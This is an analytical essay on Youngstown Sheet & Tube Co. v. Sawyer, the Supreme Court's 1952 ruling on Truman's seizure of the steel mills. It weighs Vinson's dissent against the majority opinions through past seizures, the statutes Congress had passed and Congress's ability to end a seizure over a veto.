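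As Attorney General, Jackson publicly defended the seizure. He said that the laws a President must execute included those directing him to equip the army and navy and to carry out Lend-Lease, the program for supplying Britain and other allies, and that the Constitution gave the President "wide discretion as to method" in executing them. He argued that because Congress had appropriated the money for supplies and told the President to obtain them, the President should not let the armed forces become paralyzed for lack of them. Vinson quoted this defense at length eleven years later, and it contains most of his own argument, except the part about waiting for Congress.

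In 1952 Jackson disowned it as authority. A judge, he wrote, cannot decide a constitutional question on the strength of press statements by a lawyer for one side, "even if the advocate was himself". He also said that the two seizures were only superficially similar, and gave his reasons in a long footnote:

| | North American Aviation, 1941 | The steel mills, 1952 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | The company had binding contracts to supply defense items to the government | Nobody claimed that there were any such contracts |
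| Congress | A 1940 act let the President seize plants that refused government orders | Truman had not used the procedures that Congress provided |
| Owners | They accepted the seizure, almost to the point of consent | They obeyed under protest and sued |
| The strike | It broke the union's contract, and national labor leaders approved of the seizure; some called it a Communist-led political strike | A lawful economic disagreement between loyal parties |
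| Property | The plant held government machinery and materials, and pickets kept workers out by force | There was no government property to protect |

The owners' attitude is the most important of these differences. When an owner welcomes a seizure, nobody sues, so no court decides whether it was lawful. The government's property in the plant also matters, and Jackson mentioned protecting such property in 1941.

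His point about the 1940 act is weaker. That act applied when a manufacturer refused a government order, and North American does not seem to have refused anything. According to Jackson, its owners had admitted that the situation was beyond their control. Clark noted that Congress did not add the word "fails" to the seizure law until 1948. Probably no statute squarely covered the Inglewood seizure, which would explain why Roosevelt cited his powers in such general terms.

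Congress's reaction in 1941 fits this reading. Senator Connally proposed an amendment to let the President seize any plant where an interruption would unduly impede the defense effort. The Senate passed it and the House rejected it. Vinson cited several opponents who called it unnecessary because the President already had the power, and he noted that its supporters had not suggested it would add to the President's powers. But members vote against bills for many reasons, so the House's rejection is poor evidence that Congress thought the President already had the power.

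Vinson's main reply to Jackson's distinctions was about scale, and he did not answer them individually. Inglewood was one dispute at one plant in peacetime, while the steel strike would have shut down a whole basic industry during the Korean War, so Vinson argued that if Roosevelt could act, Truman surely could. He mentioned in a footnote that Jackson had in 1941 described the Inglewood strike as Communist-inspired and more like an insurrection. He also listed four Attorneys General who had taken a broad view of the President's powers, two of whom, Jackson and Clark, were now voting against Truman.

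The comparison of scale conflicts with Vinson's own opinion, which set aside the question of seizing "even a single industrial plant," because North American was a single plant. If Roosevelt's seizure of it was lawful, a President does not need an industry-wide shutdown to act, and the third of the eight conditions only describes the steel case. If an industry-wide shutdown is necessary, Vinson's best modern precedent was unlawful. He most likely thought the North American and steel seizures were both lawful and declined to decide more than he had to, which makes his theory a good deal broader than his remark about the single plant suggests.

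### Congress in 1943 and Montgomery Ward

Roosevelt seized a shipbuilding company and an aircraft parts plant later in 1941, before Pearl Harbor. Between the declaration of war and June 1943, he seized five more industrial companies and the nation's coal mines. Connally then reintroduced his bill, and this time it passed as the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943, which gave the President temporary power to seize plants.

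Vinson used the debates to show that Congress thought Roosevelt already had this power. Connally said the bill was meant to let the country know that Congress was "squarely behind the President". When Senator Tydings proposed to validate the seizure of the coal mines expressly, the bill's sponsors objected that this would cast doubt on the seizure's legality, and the Senate voted the proposal down. This is the best evidence in the dissent that Congress had approved of seizing plants without a statute. But it comes from the middle of a declared war, and the resulting act expired in June 1947.

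It was unclear whether the act covered Montgomery Ward. The company ran department stores and a mail-order business, while the act referred to facilities for making, producing or mining "articles or materials". In 1944 the company refused to obey a War Labor Board order about which union represented its workers in Chicago. Roosevelt seized the Chicago properties in April and gave them back after the workers held an election. In December, after the company defied several more orders, he seized its properties across the country.

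According to Vinson, Biddle advised that the President could seize the stores whether or not the 1943 act covered them, but Frankfurter wrote that Biddle's opinion rested on the act. Both may be right if Biddle relied on the statute and treated the President's own power as a fallback. Vinson also quoted a House committee that called the seizure the President's "plain duty", although he acknowledged that the committee had divided along party lines.

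The courts did not settle the question either. A federal trial judge ruled that the President had no seizure power without an express statute, and in 1945 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit reversed him on the ground that the 1943 act applied. Vinson wrote that the appeal judges had also indicated disapproval of the trial judge's view of presidential power, but Frankfurter wrote that they had confined themselves to the statute. The appeals decision therefore gave Vinson at most a hint of support. The one ruling directly in his favor was *Ken-Rad Tube & Lamp Corp. v. Badeau* (1944), in which a federal trial court in Kentucky held that a wartime seizure was proper with or without express statutory authority. Vinson acknowledged that the Supreme Court had never directly tested a temporary seizure of an industrial plant.

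The seizures of Montgomery Ward also served a different purpose from Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Roosevelt was punishing the company for disobeying orders from a board that Congress had backed, whereas the steel companies had only rejected a recommendation.

### Counting the seizures

Frankfurter attached a table of past seizures to his opinion. According to the Constitution Annotated, an official commentary that Justia reproduces, the table lists eight seizures "without definite statutory warrant" in the First World War and eleven in the Second.

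Frankfurter's own count is three. He started with Roosevelt's twelve seizures before the War Labor Disputes Act, then subtracted three that existing law had sanctioned and six that came after Congress had declared war. That left North American Aviation and the two others from the second half of 1941. He left out Wilson's seizures because Wilson had claimed statutory authority. The difference between nineteen and three seems to come mostly from how declared war and orders that cited "the Constitution and laws" in general terms are treated. The commentary counts such orders from the First World War as lacking a definite statute, while Frankfurter also considered what the officials thought they were doing.

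Vinson listed nine seizures that Roosevelt made without a statute before the 1943 act, which are Frankfurter's twelve minus the three that had statutory authority. So the two justices agreed about what had happened and disagreed about whether a declaration of war made a difference. Frankfurter had good reason to think it did, because Congress commits the country to fighting when it declares war, and a President who then seizes a factory can say he is carrying out that decision. In 1952 the government's lawyers expressly did not rely on the powers that come with a declared war, because Congress had funded the fighting in Korea without declaring one.

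Even nineteen seizures would not prove that Truman's was lawful. They would show that Presidents and their lawyers sometimes believed they had the power, and that Congress did not punish them for using it. Frankfurter's test requires more. He thought that three seizures in six months fell short of 252 withdrawals of land in 80 years in number, scope, duration and legal justification. Vinson replied that the lack of a Supreme Court ruling did not show the seizures were illegal, which is true, but it does not show they were legal either. Jackson observed that prudent Presidents had avoided relying on vague claims of power in ways that would provoke a test in court.

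A count of seizures also leaves out the occasions when Presidents went to Congress first. Before the United States entered the First World War, Wilson asked Congress to approve the arming of merchant ships, although he said he no doubt already had the authority. In 1941, the year of the Inglewood seizure, Franklin Roosevelt asked for a statute allowing him to take over foreign ships stranded in American harbors, and he soon got one. Theodore Roosevelt, another of Vinson's examples, only considered seizing the Pennsylvania coal mines, and his Attorney General, Philander Knox, advised him against the theory of presidential power behind the plan.

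Vinson's broader list of presidential initiatives has a similar weakness, because some of the items rested on statutes. He cited the proclamation that closed the nation's banks in March 1933, but Franklin Roosevelt had relied solely on a 1917 act to issue it. He also cited the 1940 exchange of old destroyers for British bases. Roosevelt had legal advice that Congress had authorized him to transfer the destroyers, and he held back some smaller boats because a statute prohibited transferring them.

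Vinson could have answered that Presidents who went to Congress had time to do so, and that his argument was only about those who lacked the time. That answer is fair for Lincoln in 1861 but less convincing for Truman, who had known about the threatened steel strike since December and never asked Congress for the power to seize the mills. Truman could say, though, that he had hoped for a settlement until the evening of 8 April.

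## Had Congress already ruled out seizure?

In 1947, five years before Truman claimed the power to seize the steel mills, the House of Representatives considered letting the President seize any industry where a threatened shutdown endangered the country. It rejected the proposal by more than three to one.

Public argument in 1952 was mostly about emergency power. Newspaper editors asked Truman that April whether he could also seize newspapers and radio stations. He replied that in similar circumstances a President had to do whatever he believed was best for the country, according to the political scientist Adler (2002) in *The Steel Seizure Case and Inherent Presidential Power*. Adler thinks the case is famous because the Supreme Court rejected claims like this one.

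Tanenhaus (1956), in *The Supreme Court and Presidential Power*, pointed out that only Black and Douglas wanted to confine the President to powers that the Constitution or a statute specifically gave him. The other seven justices found this too inflexible. For them, the case depended on whether Congress had forbidden seizure as a way of handling industrial disputes. Burton, Clark, Frankfurter and Jackson thought it had, and Vinson, Reed and Minton thought it had not.

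The two sides were reading the same three statutes:

| Law in force in 1952 | The case that Congress had ruled out seizure | The dissent's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Taft-Hartley Act, 1947 | Congress refused to include a seizure power and told the President to report back if a dispute outlasted the 80 days | The procedure was optional, and no provision prohibited seizure |
| Selective Service Act, 1948, section 18 | Congress set conditions for seizing a plant, and Truman met none of them | Congress accepted seizure as a method, even in less vital cases |
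| Defense Production Act, 1950, on property | The President could take real property only by condemnation, a court procedure for compulsory purchase | Congress accepted that defense might require taking property |
| Defense Production Act, 1950, on labor disputes | The procedures were voluntary and did not include seizure | Congress had opened a separate route for defense disputes, and Truman had followed it to the end |

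### The 1947 vote

Under Taft-Hartley, a President who believed that an actual or threatened strike across all or much of an industry would imperil the national health or safety could appoint a board of inquiry. After the board reported, he could have the Attorney General ask a federal court to forbid the strike. Sixty days of cooling off and negotiation followed, then twenty days in which the workers voted on the employer's final offer. If the two sides still had no agreement, the court order ended and the union could strike. The President then had to send Congress a full report, with any recommendations.

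Congress wrote this procedure after telephone and coal strikes in the winter of 1946, just as the wartime power to seize plants was expiring. Members had recently seen Presidents use seizure. The amendment that the House rejected would have allowed the President to seize an industry where necessary "to preserve and protect the public health and security".

Senator Robert Taft, who chaired the Senate's labor committee, explained why it had also decided against a seizure power. If seizure were always available, he said, whichever side expected better terms from the government would stop bargaining seriously. He had considered drafting a bill to let the government seize plants and even union funds, but he was unwilling to pass such a law before an actual emergency. Congress could pass one for the particular case, and he thought eighty days would give it plenty of time.

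Truman understood the bill in much the same way. In his 1947 veto message, he complained that it would force the President to hand the whole problem to Congress. Congress overrode the veto.

From this history Frankfurter concluded that Congress had withheld the power as clearly as if it had written a prohibition. He paraphrased Congress's message to the President as "You may not seize," and thought it would have been almost insulting to put that into the statute. He also noted that the Supreme Court had recently treated what members of Congress said about these same sections as part of the Act.

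A decent objection to this is that Congress makes law by passing a text, and a rejected amendment was never passed. Refusing to give the President a power is also different from forbidding him to use one he may already have. If the Constitution let Truman seize the mills, the House could not take that power away merely by declining to grant it by statute as well.

Vinson applied this reasoning to 1941, when the House rejected Senator Connally's seizure amendment, but his dissent never mentions the 1947 vote. This is a serious omission, given how heavily the other side relied on that vote. The government's lawyers addressed the issue only briefly. Their *Brief for Petitioner* has sixteen pages arguing that Truman did not have to use Taft-Hartley, and about three arguing that the Act left him free to seize.

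Members also gave different reasons for the two rejections. Several opponents of the 1941 amendment said that the President already had the power, while the leading supporters of the 1947 Act said that the President would have to come back to Congress. The Act fits their explanation, since it would be strange to require a report to Congress after the eighty days if the President could then seize the industry anyway. The 1947 evidence therefore supports Frankfurter much more strongly than a failed amendment usually would, although he overstated it when he treated it as equal to an express ban.

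A defender of Truman could add that Congress was legislating for peacetime in 1947 and could not have foreseen Korea. Frankfurter replied that Truman asked Congress for new powers after the fighting began, received most of them, and never suggested that he needed this one. Senator Irving Ives had told the Senate in 1950 that Congress did not expect to adjourn during the emergency and would be "readily available" to pass whatever law was needed if a serious stoppage threatened despite Taft-Hartley. This weakens Vinson's argument that the President might be the only person able to act in time.

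### A separate route for defense disputes

Vinson's main answer was that Congress had changed its approach after 1947. Title V of the DPA called for "effective procedures" for settling labor disputes that affected national defense. It let the President call conferences of labor and management and carry out what they agreed. The committees behind it expected him to set up a board like the War Labor Board of the Second World War.

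Soon after Truman gave the Wage Stabilization Board a role in labor disputes in 1951, Congress held hearings on that role, and the Board's chairman explained how its work related to the Taft-Hartley procedure. Representative Lucas then proposed an amendment to abolish the role. The House debated it at length and defeated it by 217 votes to 113. A senator withdrew a similar proposal, and Congress extended the Defense Production Act without changing the Board's powers over disputes.

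Vinson concluded that by December 1951 Truman had two lawful routes, Taft-Hartley for peacetime disputes and another for disputes arising from the defense program. The union could have pushed him to use Taft-Hartley by refusing to cooperate, but it agreed to wait, and the companies did not object to his choice of the defense route. The Wage Stabilization Board could also check a proposed raise against the government's wage rules, which a Taft-Hartley board of inquiry could not do. By the time Truman acted, the union had delayed its strike for 99 days, while a Taft-Hartley order could have delayed it for at most 80.

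This is a good answer to the charge that Truman dodged the law when he sent the dispute to the Board. Frankfurter accepted that Congress had tacitly approved of the Board seeking voluntary settlements, and Burton agreed that Congress had authorized that course. But Vinson overstated this when he called the Board's procedure a "legislative creation". Truman created it by executive order, and Congress looked at the arrangement and left it alone. A Senate committee reported in 1951 that the Board did not rely on Title V for its authority.

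The answer does not justify Truman's seizure of the mills, though. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, Burton declined to decide whether the Board's procedure was equivalent to Taft-Hartley's. He reasoned that neither authorized the seizure of a private industry, so exhausting both would not have given Truman that power.

The comparison of 99 days with 80 has the same problem. Clark called it "somewhat hyperbolic" to say that Truman had in substance complied with Taft-Hartley. Even if he had, the eighty days would have run out by 8 April. He would then have had to report to Congress, and the union could have struck unless Congress stopped it. Truman sent Congress a message the next morning, but he had already taken the mills. Frankfurter thought that neither this message nor the later letter met the Act's requirement, because Congress had wanted an account of the failed negotiations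 that it could use to make its own decision.

Truman could also have used Taft-Hartley after the Board failed. He objected that the mills would stand idle for a week or two before a court could act. He could have avoided some of that delay by appointing a board of inquiry in late March, when the companies turned down the recommendations. But that might have upset the bargaining, and he would have been asking workers who had already waited three months to wait almost three more. The American Institute in Taiwan's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v Sawyer (1952)*, a short summary of the case, gives a simpler explanation, that Truman refused to use the law because he had opposed it. Both motives are plausible.

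Vinson's best evidence from 1951 may be in a footnote. The sponsor of the Lucas amendment warned the House that the Wage Stabilization Board resembled the old War Labor Board, and reminded members that the government had seized plants whose owners disobeyed the earlier board. The House kept the Wage Stabilization Board anyway. One could infer that members knew seizure might follow and accepted the risk.

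But from 1943 the wartime President had a statutory power to seize plants, in a different section from the one that set up the War Labor Board. Congress gave the President nothing like it in the DPA, and Frankfurter thought the omission was too obvious to be an accident. The Senate committee that studied the new Board reported that parties were free to disregard its recommendations. It did mention a presidential power to seize plants, but that power came from the Selective Service Act. A member who voted to keep the Board could reasonably have thought he was voting to keep a mediator.

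### From lesser cases to greater ones

Vinson also used the statutes that did allow seizures to support his claim that no statute prohibited this one. He reasoned that since Congress had authorized seizures in cases "not necessarily crucial to the defense program", it could hardly have meant to prohibit them where the program depended on them.

The main example is section 18 of the Selective Service Act, which Congress left unchanged when it renamed the Act in 1951. The section applied to goods that Congress had authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the Atomic Energy Commission. The President first had to consult the National Security Resources Board. He could then order the goods from any company able to produce them, but had to tell the company that he was using this section. If the company refused or failed to deliver in the time he set, he could take immediate possession of its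 plant and run it to produce what the government required. The section also let him seize the properties of a steel producer that failed to allocate steel for defense as directed.

Vinson also cited the DPA, which let the President requisition equipment and condemn real property for defense. Clark read it as allowing the President to take real property only through ordinary condemnation proceedings, which Truman had not started.

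Lawyers can draw two opposite inferences from a limited permission. Suppose a hospital lets nurses open a locked drug cabinet for patients in severe pain. A nurse who opens it to save a dying patient has surely done nothing wrong, because the reason for the rule applies even more strongly to her case and nobody seems to have reserved that decision for someone else. Now suppose the rule requires nurses to call a doctor first, and the hospital considered an exception for emergencies and rejected it. A nurse who skips the call can no longer argue that the greater need gives her greater power, because the hospital wanted a doctor to decide even in emergencies.

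Vinson's inference would therefore have been defensible if Congress had passed section 18 and never considered strikes. But Congress had attached conditions to the seizure power and had separately refused to authorize seizure for shutdowns. If the President could also seize plants unconditionally whenever the need was great enough, the conditions would bind him only in less important cases, and he could avoid them by finding that the need was great.

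It is also odd to describe section 18 as dealing with lesser cases, because Congress wrote it for military goods the country needed promptly, and Truman cited a very similar need.

The section might also have been a poor fit because the army bought tanks and shells, while most steel went to civilian customers. Clark addressed part of this problem in a footnote. He wrote that the government could apparently have ordered the types of steel it needed and told the mills to ship them directly to the makers of planes, tanks and munitions, and that the orders did not have to take up a mill's whole capacity. He added that the government had not explained in the record, the briefs or the oral argument why it didn't do this. Speed was probably not the obstacle, since Wilson's officials had moved quickly in 1918.

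Events after the ruling support Clark. The lawyer Cotter writes in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952)* that the strike that followed lasted fifty days, until Truman threatened to use his powers under the Selective Service Act. Section 18 was usable at least as a threat. This does not prove that Truman could have used it to keep every mill running in April, since section 18 let the government operate a plant only for its own requirements. Using it to run the mills for carmakers and builders would have been doubtful.

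Jackson thought Congress had covered this gap as well. The government could use section 18 or condemnation to get supplies for itself, and Taft-Hartley when a strike threatened the general economy. None of these laws gave Truman what he wanted, an uninterrupted supply of steel for everyone until the dispute ended. But Congress had chosen to preserve the right to strike after eighty days, so it had accepted that some strikes would interrupt supply unless Congress itself stepped in.

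### Clark's vote

Clark came closest to Vinson of the justices in the majority, and his opinion shows that they differed little on the Constitution. He began with *Little v. Barreme* (1804), a case from the undeclared naval war with France. Congress had authorized the seizure of American ships sailing to French ports. The President's instructions also covered ships sailing from them, and the navy seized the *Flying Fish* on its way from one. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that the President might well have been able to order such seizures if Congress had not dealt with the matter. Because Congress had authorized only the seizure of ships going to French ports, the instructions were unlawful.

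*Little v. Barreme* poses a problem for Vinson's inference from lesser cases to greater ones. The President had gone beyond the statute to suppress a trade that Congress also wanted to suppress, and a unanimous Court still ruled against him. Vinson quoted Marshall several times in the dissent but did not discuss this decision.

Clark then wrote that the Constitution gives the President "extensive authority in times of grave and imperative national emergency", and that the Constitution's survival might depend on that authority. He quoted Lincoln, who asked whether it was possible to lose the nation and yet preserve the Constitution. Clark did not care whether people called the power inherent, implied, residual or something else.

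Under Justice Clark's rule, the President must follow any specific procedures Congress has laid down for the type of crisis at hand. If there are none, his power to act "depends upon the gravity of the situation confronting the nation". Clark found three sets of procedures for the steel crisis, in the DPA, the Taft-Hartley Act and the Selective Service Act. Truman had tried only the DPA's, so Clark voted against him.

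On Clark's reasoning, Truman lost because of what Congress had done. Clark did not say that the emergency was too mild or the danger exaggerated, that a President needs a statute before he can take private property, or that eminent domain belongs to Congress alone.

Clark's rule is hard to apply because the answer depends on how one describes the crisis. If it was a national strike in a basic industry, Taft-Hartley covered it almost word for word, and Burton thought this close match proved that the Act applied. Vinson described a strike that would stop war production and that the government could avoid only by wrecking price control. Congress had not expressly provided for that combination. Clark did not say how closely the statutory procedure has to match the crisis, so a President's lawyers have every reason to describe the crisis in as much detail as possible and then argue that Congress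 did not address it.

He also did not address what happens when a President follows every procedure and they all fail. In 1952 this hardly mattered, because section 18 allowed seizure and Taft-Hartley returned the problem to Congress.

### Who accepted a power to act in an emergency?

Vinson, Reed, Minton and Clark accepted that a President has some power to deal with a grave emergency without a statute. The constitutional scholar Fisher notes in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)* that only Black and Douglas insisted on specific constitutional or statutory authority for a seizure. Douglas thought Congress could ratify a seizure afterwards, but that the seizure was unlawful until it did.

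The remaining three avoided the question to different degrees. Burton found no power to seize the mills "under the present circumstances". He distinguished the steel case from an emergency for which Congress had outlined no policy, and from an imminent invasion or attack. He also noted that nobody claimed the seizure was a military command to a nation waging total war. He did not indicate how he would have voted in any of those situations.

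Frankfurter said he would exceed his authority if he discussed the question. But Truman would probably still have struggled to win Frankfurter's vote, because the seizure had failed his test of past practice.

Jackson's uncertain middle category leaves some room for emergency action, but he was the most worried about it. He suspected that emergency powers tend to create emergencies, and pointed out that German governments under the Weimar Constitution had suspended individual rights more than 250 times in 13 years. He thought such powers were compatible with free government only if someone other than the executive controlled them. He preferred the American practice of granting emergency powers by statute in advance, and noted that the Attorney General had counted 99 such grants in 1939. Since Congress could act so easily, he saw no real need for emergency power without a statute.

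So if Congress had been completely silent, Truman would have needed only one of these three to join the four, a much closer contest than the actual six to three. This is still a guess about a case the Supreme Court did not have, and the four disagreed about what counts as silence. Vinson was prepared to let the President act even where several statutes covered the same subject. Clark was not, so a President relying on his vote would need a crisis for which Congress had made no provision. Such a crisis was hard to find in 1952, because Congress had authorized the seizure of production, transport, communications or storage facilities at least sixteen times since 1916, and had attached limits every time.

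## Was the seizure really temporary and subject to Congress?

Even if Vinson misread the 1947 vote, he could still argue that the seizure did Congress no harm. He maintained that Truman was holding the mills only until Congress decided what to do, and that Congress could end the seizure whenever it liked. The record of the 55-day seizure casts considerable doubt on both points.

### What Truman promised

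According to Vinson, Truman had stated his "purpose to abide by any action of Congress, whether approving or disapproving". Truman's own words were less definite. In his message of 9 April, he called the choice among other courses "a matter for the Congress to determine" and offered to help develop legislation, but he did not say that he would sign a bill returning the mills. In his letter of 21 April, he warned the Senate against "a course of negation" and hoped that any new law would keep the mills running without a break. He had more or less asked Congress not to send him a bill that only returned the mills, which was the simplest way for it to end the seizure.

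In the seizure order, as the Supreme Court printed it, Truman did not mention Congress, and he let Sawyer decide when the seizure would end.

Truman's lawyers weakened the claim that the seizure was subject to Congress. Assistant Attorney General Holmes Baldridge told Judge Pine that the only limits on executive power were the ballot box and impeachment, as Devins and Fisher recount in *The Steel Seizure Case*. Truman had announced in March that he would not run again, so by Baldridge's argument only impeachment could limit him. Truman soon acknowledged in public that the Constitution limited his powers. But a later President could revive Baldridge's argument and claim that Congress cannot take away by statute a power that comes from the Constitution.

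The administration also treated Congress's failure to outlaw the seizure as approval, as Frankfurter's questioning of the government's lawyer in the Supreme Court showed. Truman reasoned similarly in a speech to both houses on 10 June (Truman Library, 1952). He said that Congress had taken no action and that "accordingly" the government had gone on running the mills.

Congress's silence is poor evidence of either approval or disapproval. The companies were in court within a day of the seizure, and by 3 May the Supreme Court had taken the case. A member who thought the seizure illegal could reasonably have waited a month for the justices to rule before starting a fight with the President, and a member who wanted the mills kept open had no need to act.

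No court could have made Truman keep his promise. To his credit, he returned the mills on the day he lost. But Jackson opened his opinion by warning against confusing the permanent office with its temporary occupant, and Vinson's rule would have applied to every later President.

### Who has to find the votes

In March 1950 a coal strike had nearly exhausted the country's coal stocks. Truman (1950), in *Special Message to the Congress on the Coal Strike*, reported the emergency to Congress and asked it to legislate, which required a majority in each house. In 1952 he seized the steel mills first and reported to Congress the next morning, so his opponents had to pass a law to end the seizure, and he could veto it.

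| Votes needed if every member votes | Senate in 1952 (96 members) | Senate today (100 members) | House (435 members) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To authorize a seizure in advance | 49 | 51 | 218 |
| To end a seizure over the President's veto | 64 | 67 | 290 |
| To sustain the veto and keep the seizure going | 33 | 34 | 146 |

A President's veto stands unless both houses override it, so in 1952, 33 senators could have kept the mills under government control against the other 63 and the entire House. A seizure also shifts the benefit of congressional inaction from the owners to the government, which keeps the property if a bill to end the seizure dies in committee.

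Truman's party had 49 senators and 235 representatives, according to ProQuest's *82nd Congress*. He could have sustained a veto with about two-thirds of the Democrats in either house. He would likely have had those votes, but it was far from certain, because Congress overrode his veto of an immigration bill that June.

A Senate vote in June, after Truman had lost in court, suggests that Congress might not have been able to end the seizure over his veto. In his speech on June 10, he asked Congress for a law that would let the government run the mills until the two sides settled. The Senate rejected a proposal along these lines by 47 votes to 32. If the same 79 senators had voted the same way in May on a bill to end the seizure, and Truman had vetoed it, his opponents would have had only 47 of the 53 votes they needed to override him.

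Some senators who would have authorized a seizure by law might have refused to defend one that had no law behind it. More elaborate seizure plans also did worse. Senator Maybank's plan, which would also have set up a price and wage board, lost 68 to 12, according to *82nd Congress > Senate > Vote 270* in the roll-call database Voteview. Senator Morse's plan, which would have amended the Taft-Hartley Act, lost 54 to 26 the next day, as *82nd Congress > Senate > Vote 274* shows. Either majority would have been enough to override a veto.

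A defender of Vinson could say that Congress has other ways to make a President give in. The senators who wanted to cut off money for the seizure in April planned to do it in a large spending bill, and Truman could not have vetoed their amendment without vetoing the rest of the bill. This pressure would have worked less well than usual in 1952, because the companies' managers were still collecting revenue and paying expenses, and the government needed little money from Congress to keep the mills running.

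### After *Chadha*

In 1952 Congress had a way around the veto, at least for powers it had granted by statute. It could include a provision letting the two houses end the power early by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the President for signature, as it had in the Lend-Lease Act of 1941. Some later statutes let a single house cancel an executive decision.

The Supreme Court ended this practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed his student visa, and the Attorney General used a power under the immigration laws to let him stay. Those laws also let either house of Congress reverse such a decision, and the House of Representatives did. The Court held that Congress may change a person's legal rights only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the President, who may veto it.

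The ruling would not have changed Truman's legal position, since he was not using a power that Congress had granted. But a promise like his would mean less today, because a majority of both houses can no longer order a President to stop, even under a statute that gives them that right. They can still ask him to stop, and he can choose to comply. Truman's own record is discouraging. On 10 June the Senate asked him, by 49 votes to 30, to use the Taft-Hartley Act against the strike. He had told Congress that day that doing so would be unfair and futile, and he did not do it.

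*Chadha* left one safeguard intact, a fixed expiration date. If a seizure lapsed after thirty days without approval, Congress would not have to pass anything to end it, and the President would need majorities to extend it, just as he would have needed them to authorize it beforehand. Frankfurter set aside a similar case, a short seizure that ends automatically. A President could write an expiration date into his own order, but he could extend it with another order, so the limit is dependable only if Congress or a court imposes it.

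### The seizure and a stay, point by point

Vinson's comparison with a judicial stay suggests the kind of control that a court has over its own temporary orders. For example, on 30 April, after Judge Pine had ruled against the government, the Court of Appeals suspended his injunction at the government's request. It required the government to ask the Supreme Court by 2 May to take the case, and its order would last only until the Supreme Court acted on that request.

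A judge considering a stay normally asks whether the applicant has a good chance of winning, and weighs the harm to each side and to the public. Truman, by contrast, decided on his own request, and he was hardly neutral, since he spent much of his broadcast on the night of the seizure attacking the companies. Vinson's evidence on the emergency covers the harm. But he offered no evidence that Congress would probably approve, which is the equivalent of a good chance of winning, and the Senate's votes in June suggest that it would not have.

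Courts also often require a party seeking a stay to post a bond, so that the other side can recover its losses if the stay proves mistaken. The steel companies had no bond, only a claim to compensation, which might fail when they needed it most, if the seizure was unlawful.

The best reply is that the courts did control the seizure, though a little late. The companies had a hearing the day after the seizure and a final ruling within eight weeks. No judge could have given Truman permission in advance, because courts do not assign control of steel mills. So the comparison describes how the seizure worked out better than it describes the power Truman claimed, and it depends on courts moving as fast as they did in 1952.

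Truman's intention to preserve the status quo is also doubtful. In his letter to the Senate he objected to a Taft-Hartley injunction because it would "freeze the status quo" at the old wages, which the workers would rightly resent. On 3 May he told the two sides that the government would be changing wages and working conditions and that neither side would like the result. The companies' brief, which Lone Dissent reproduces, described Sawyer as "altogether candid" about his intention to act. The Supreme Court stopped the administration by freezing wages the same day. Vinson's statement on 2 June that the seizure had maintained the status quo was true largely because the Court had required it.

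### Lawmaking, money and the habit of emergency

Black's objection would hold even if Truman had seized the mills for a single day. He compared the order to a statute because it gave reasons for a policy, proclaimed the policy as a rule for others to follow, and authorized an official to issue further regulations. Black wrote that the Constitution gives a President only two roles in making laws, recommending the ones he thinks wise and vetoing the ones he thinks bad.

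A defender of Vinson can answer that officials routinely issue orders in this form when they carry out statutes, so the form proves nothing. The order also applied only to a list of named companies, and a statute could have displaced it at any moment, much as one could have displaced Taft's withdrawal of the oil lands. This answer is fair on possession of the mills but much weaker on Sawyer's power to set wages and working conditions, since Congress had written detailed laws about how workers and employers reach those terms. The veto also supports Black's argument, because a President who seizes first can use it to protect a rule that Congress never passed.

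Douglas argued that only Congress can authorize a taking because only Congress can pay for it. He cited a 1920 decision about a North American Company unconnected with the aircraft plant. In that decision, Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that the government owes compensation only when the officer who took the property had authority from Congress, either directly or through an official whom Congress had empowered. If that is right, Vinson was wrong to be certain that the steel companies would be paid.

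The dissent's best answer is *Pewee Coal*, decided a year before. The government took over that mine on 1 May 1943, along with most of the nation's coal mines, and Congress did not pass the War Labor Disputes Act until late June. The Supreme Court still held that the owner was entitled to compensation. The justices considered whether there had been a taking and who should bear the operating losses, but not whether Roosevelt had needed a statute. Since 1887, Congress had also allowed owners to sue the United States for money on constitutional claims, which meets part of Douglas's point. But the government would still owe money that Congress never agreed to spend. Congress could have voted in May to return the steel mills, but it could not have cancelled what the government already owed for April.

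Jackson worried that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies" in the future. In his German example, the president could suspend individual rights only "temporarily", but Hitler persuaded President Hindenburg to suspend them, and they were never restored. In France, only parliament could declare a state of siege, and it could also end one. British ministers had enormous powers in both world wars, but Parliament had granted those powers and could dismiss the ministers.

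The German case is closer to Vinson's theory than Jackson made it sound. The Weimar constitution required the president to tell the Reichstag, the German parliament, about emergency measures at once and to revoke them if it asked. When the Reichstag asked in July 1930, President Hindenburg dissolved it and issued the measures again. The German constitution contained stronger forms of the two safeguards Vinson praised in Truman's seizure, a prompt report and a duty to obey the legislature, but they did not stop Hindenburg.

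Vinson could have replied, with good reason, that an American President cannot dissolve Congress or dismiss the judges. The Supreme Court ended Truman's emergency measure within eight weeks. Vinson also thought that a weak executive was dangerous too, and that the framers had known this. Truman's seizure of the steel mills, which paid the companies in full and left their managers in place, was very different from what happened in Weimar Germany.

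The reply does not address Senator Taft's more modest worry of 1947, that people who expect the government to step in will stop trying to settle. Truman told Congress the opposite in June 1952. He said that under a seizure the companies might get less than their normal profits and the workers less than they thought they deserved, so both would want a settlement. The steel dispute gives little evidence for either view, because the two sides failed to agree in two rounds of talks while the government held the mills and failed again in early June after it had returned them.

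### The strike that followed

The strike lasted 53 days, from 2 June to 24 July, according to Wikipedia's *1952 steel strike*, and ended on much the same terms the union had proposed that spring. The government let the companies raise prices by about $5 a ton, less than half of what they had asked for but more than Truman had said the law already allowed. Price controls remained in place after the settlement until President Eisenhower lifted them early in 1953. This is awkward for Vinson, who had accepted that Truman had to choose between a seizure and the destruction of one program or the other.

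The military effects are harder to judge. In his broadcast on 8 April, Truman said that one immediate effect of a halt in steel production would be that the country would have to stop making the shells and bombs that were going straight to Korea (Truman Library, 1952). Eight days into the strike, he told Congress that the country should be able to meet its most critical military needs because the companies and the union had promised to cooperate on steel for the troops, but that this would not cover everything the defense program needed.

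Historians have been skeptical of the emergency. Devins and Fisher report that Maeva Marcus, who wrote a standard history of the case, found that newspapers first seriously questioned the extent of the emergency after Judge Pine's ruling. Many industries held large stocks of steel products at the time, which makes the government's evidence look weaker than it did to Vinson.

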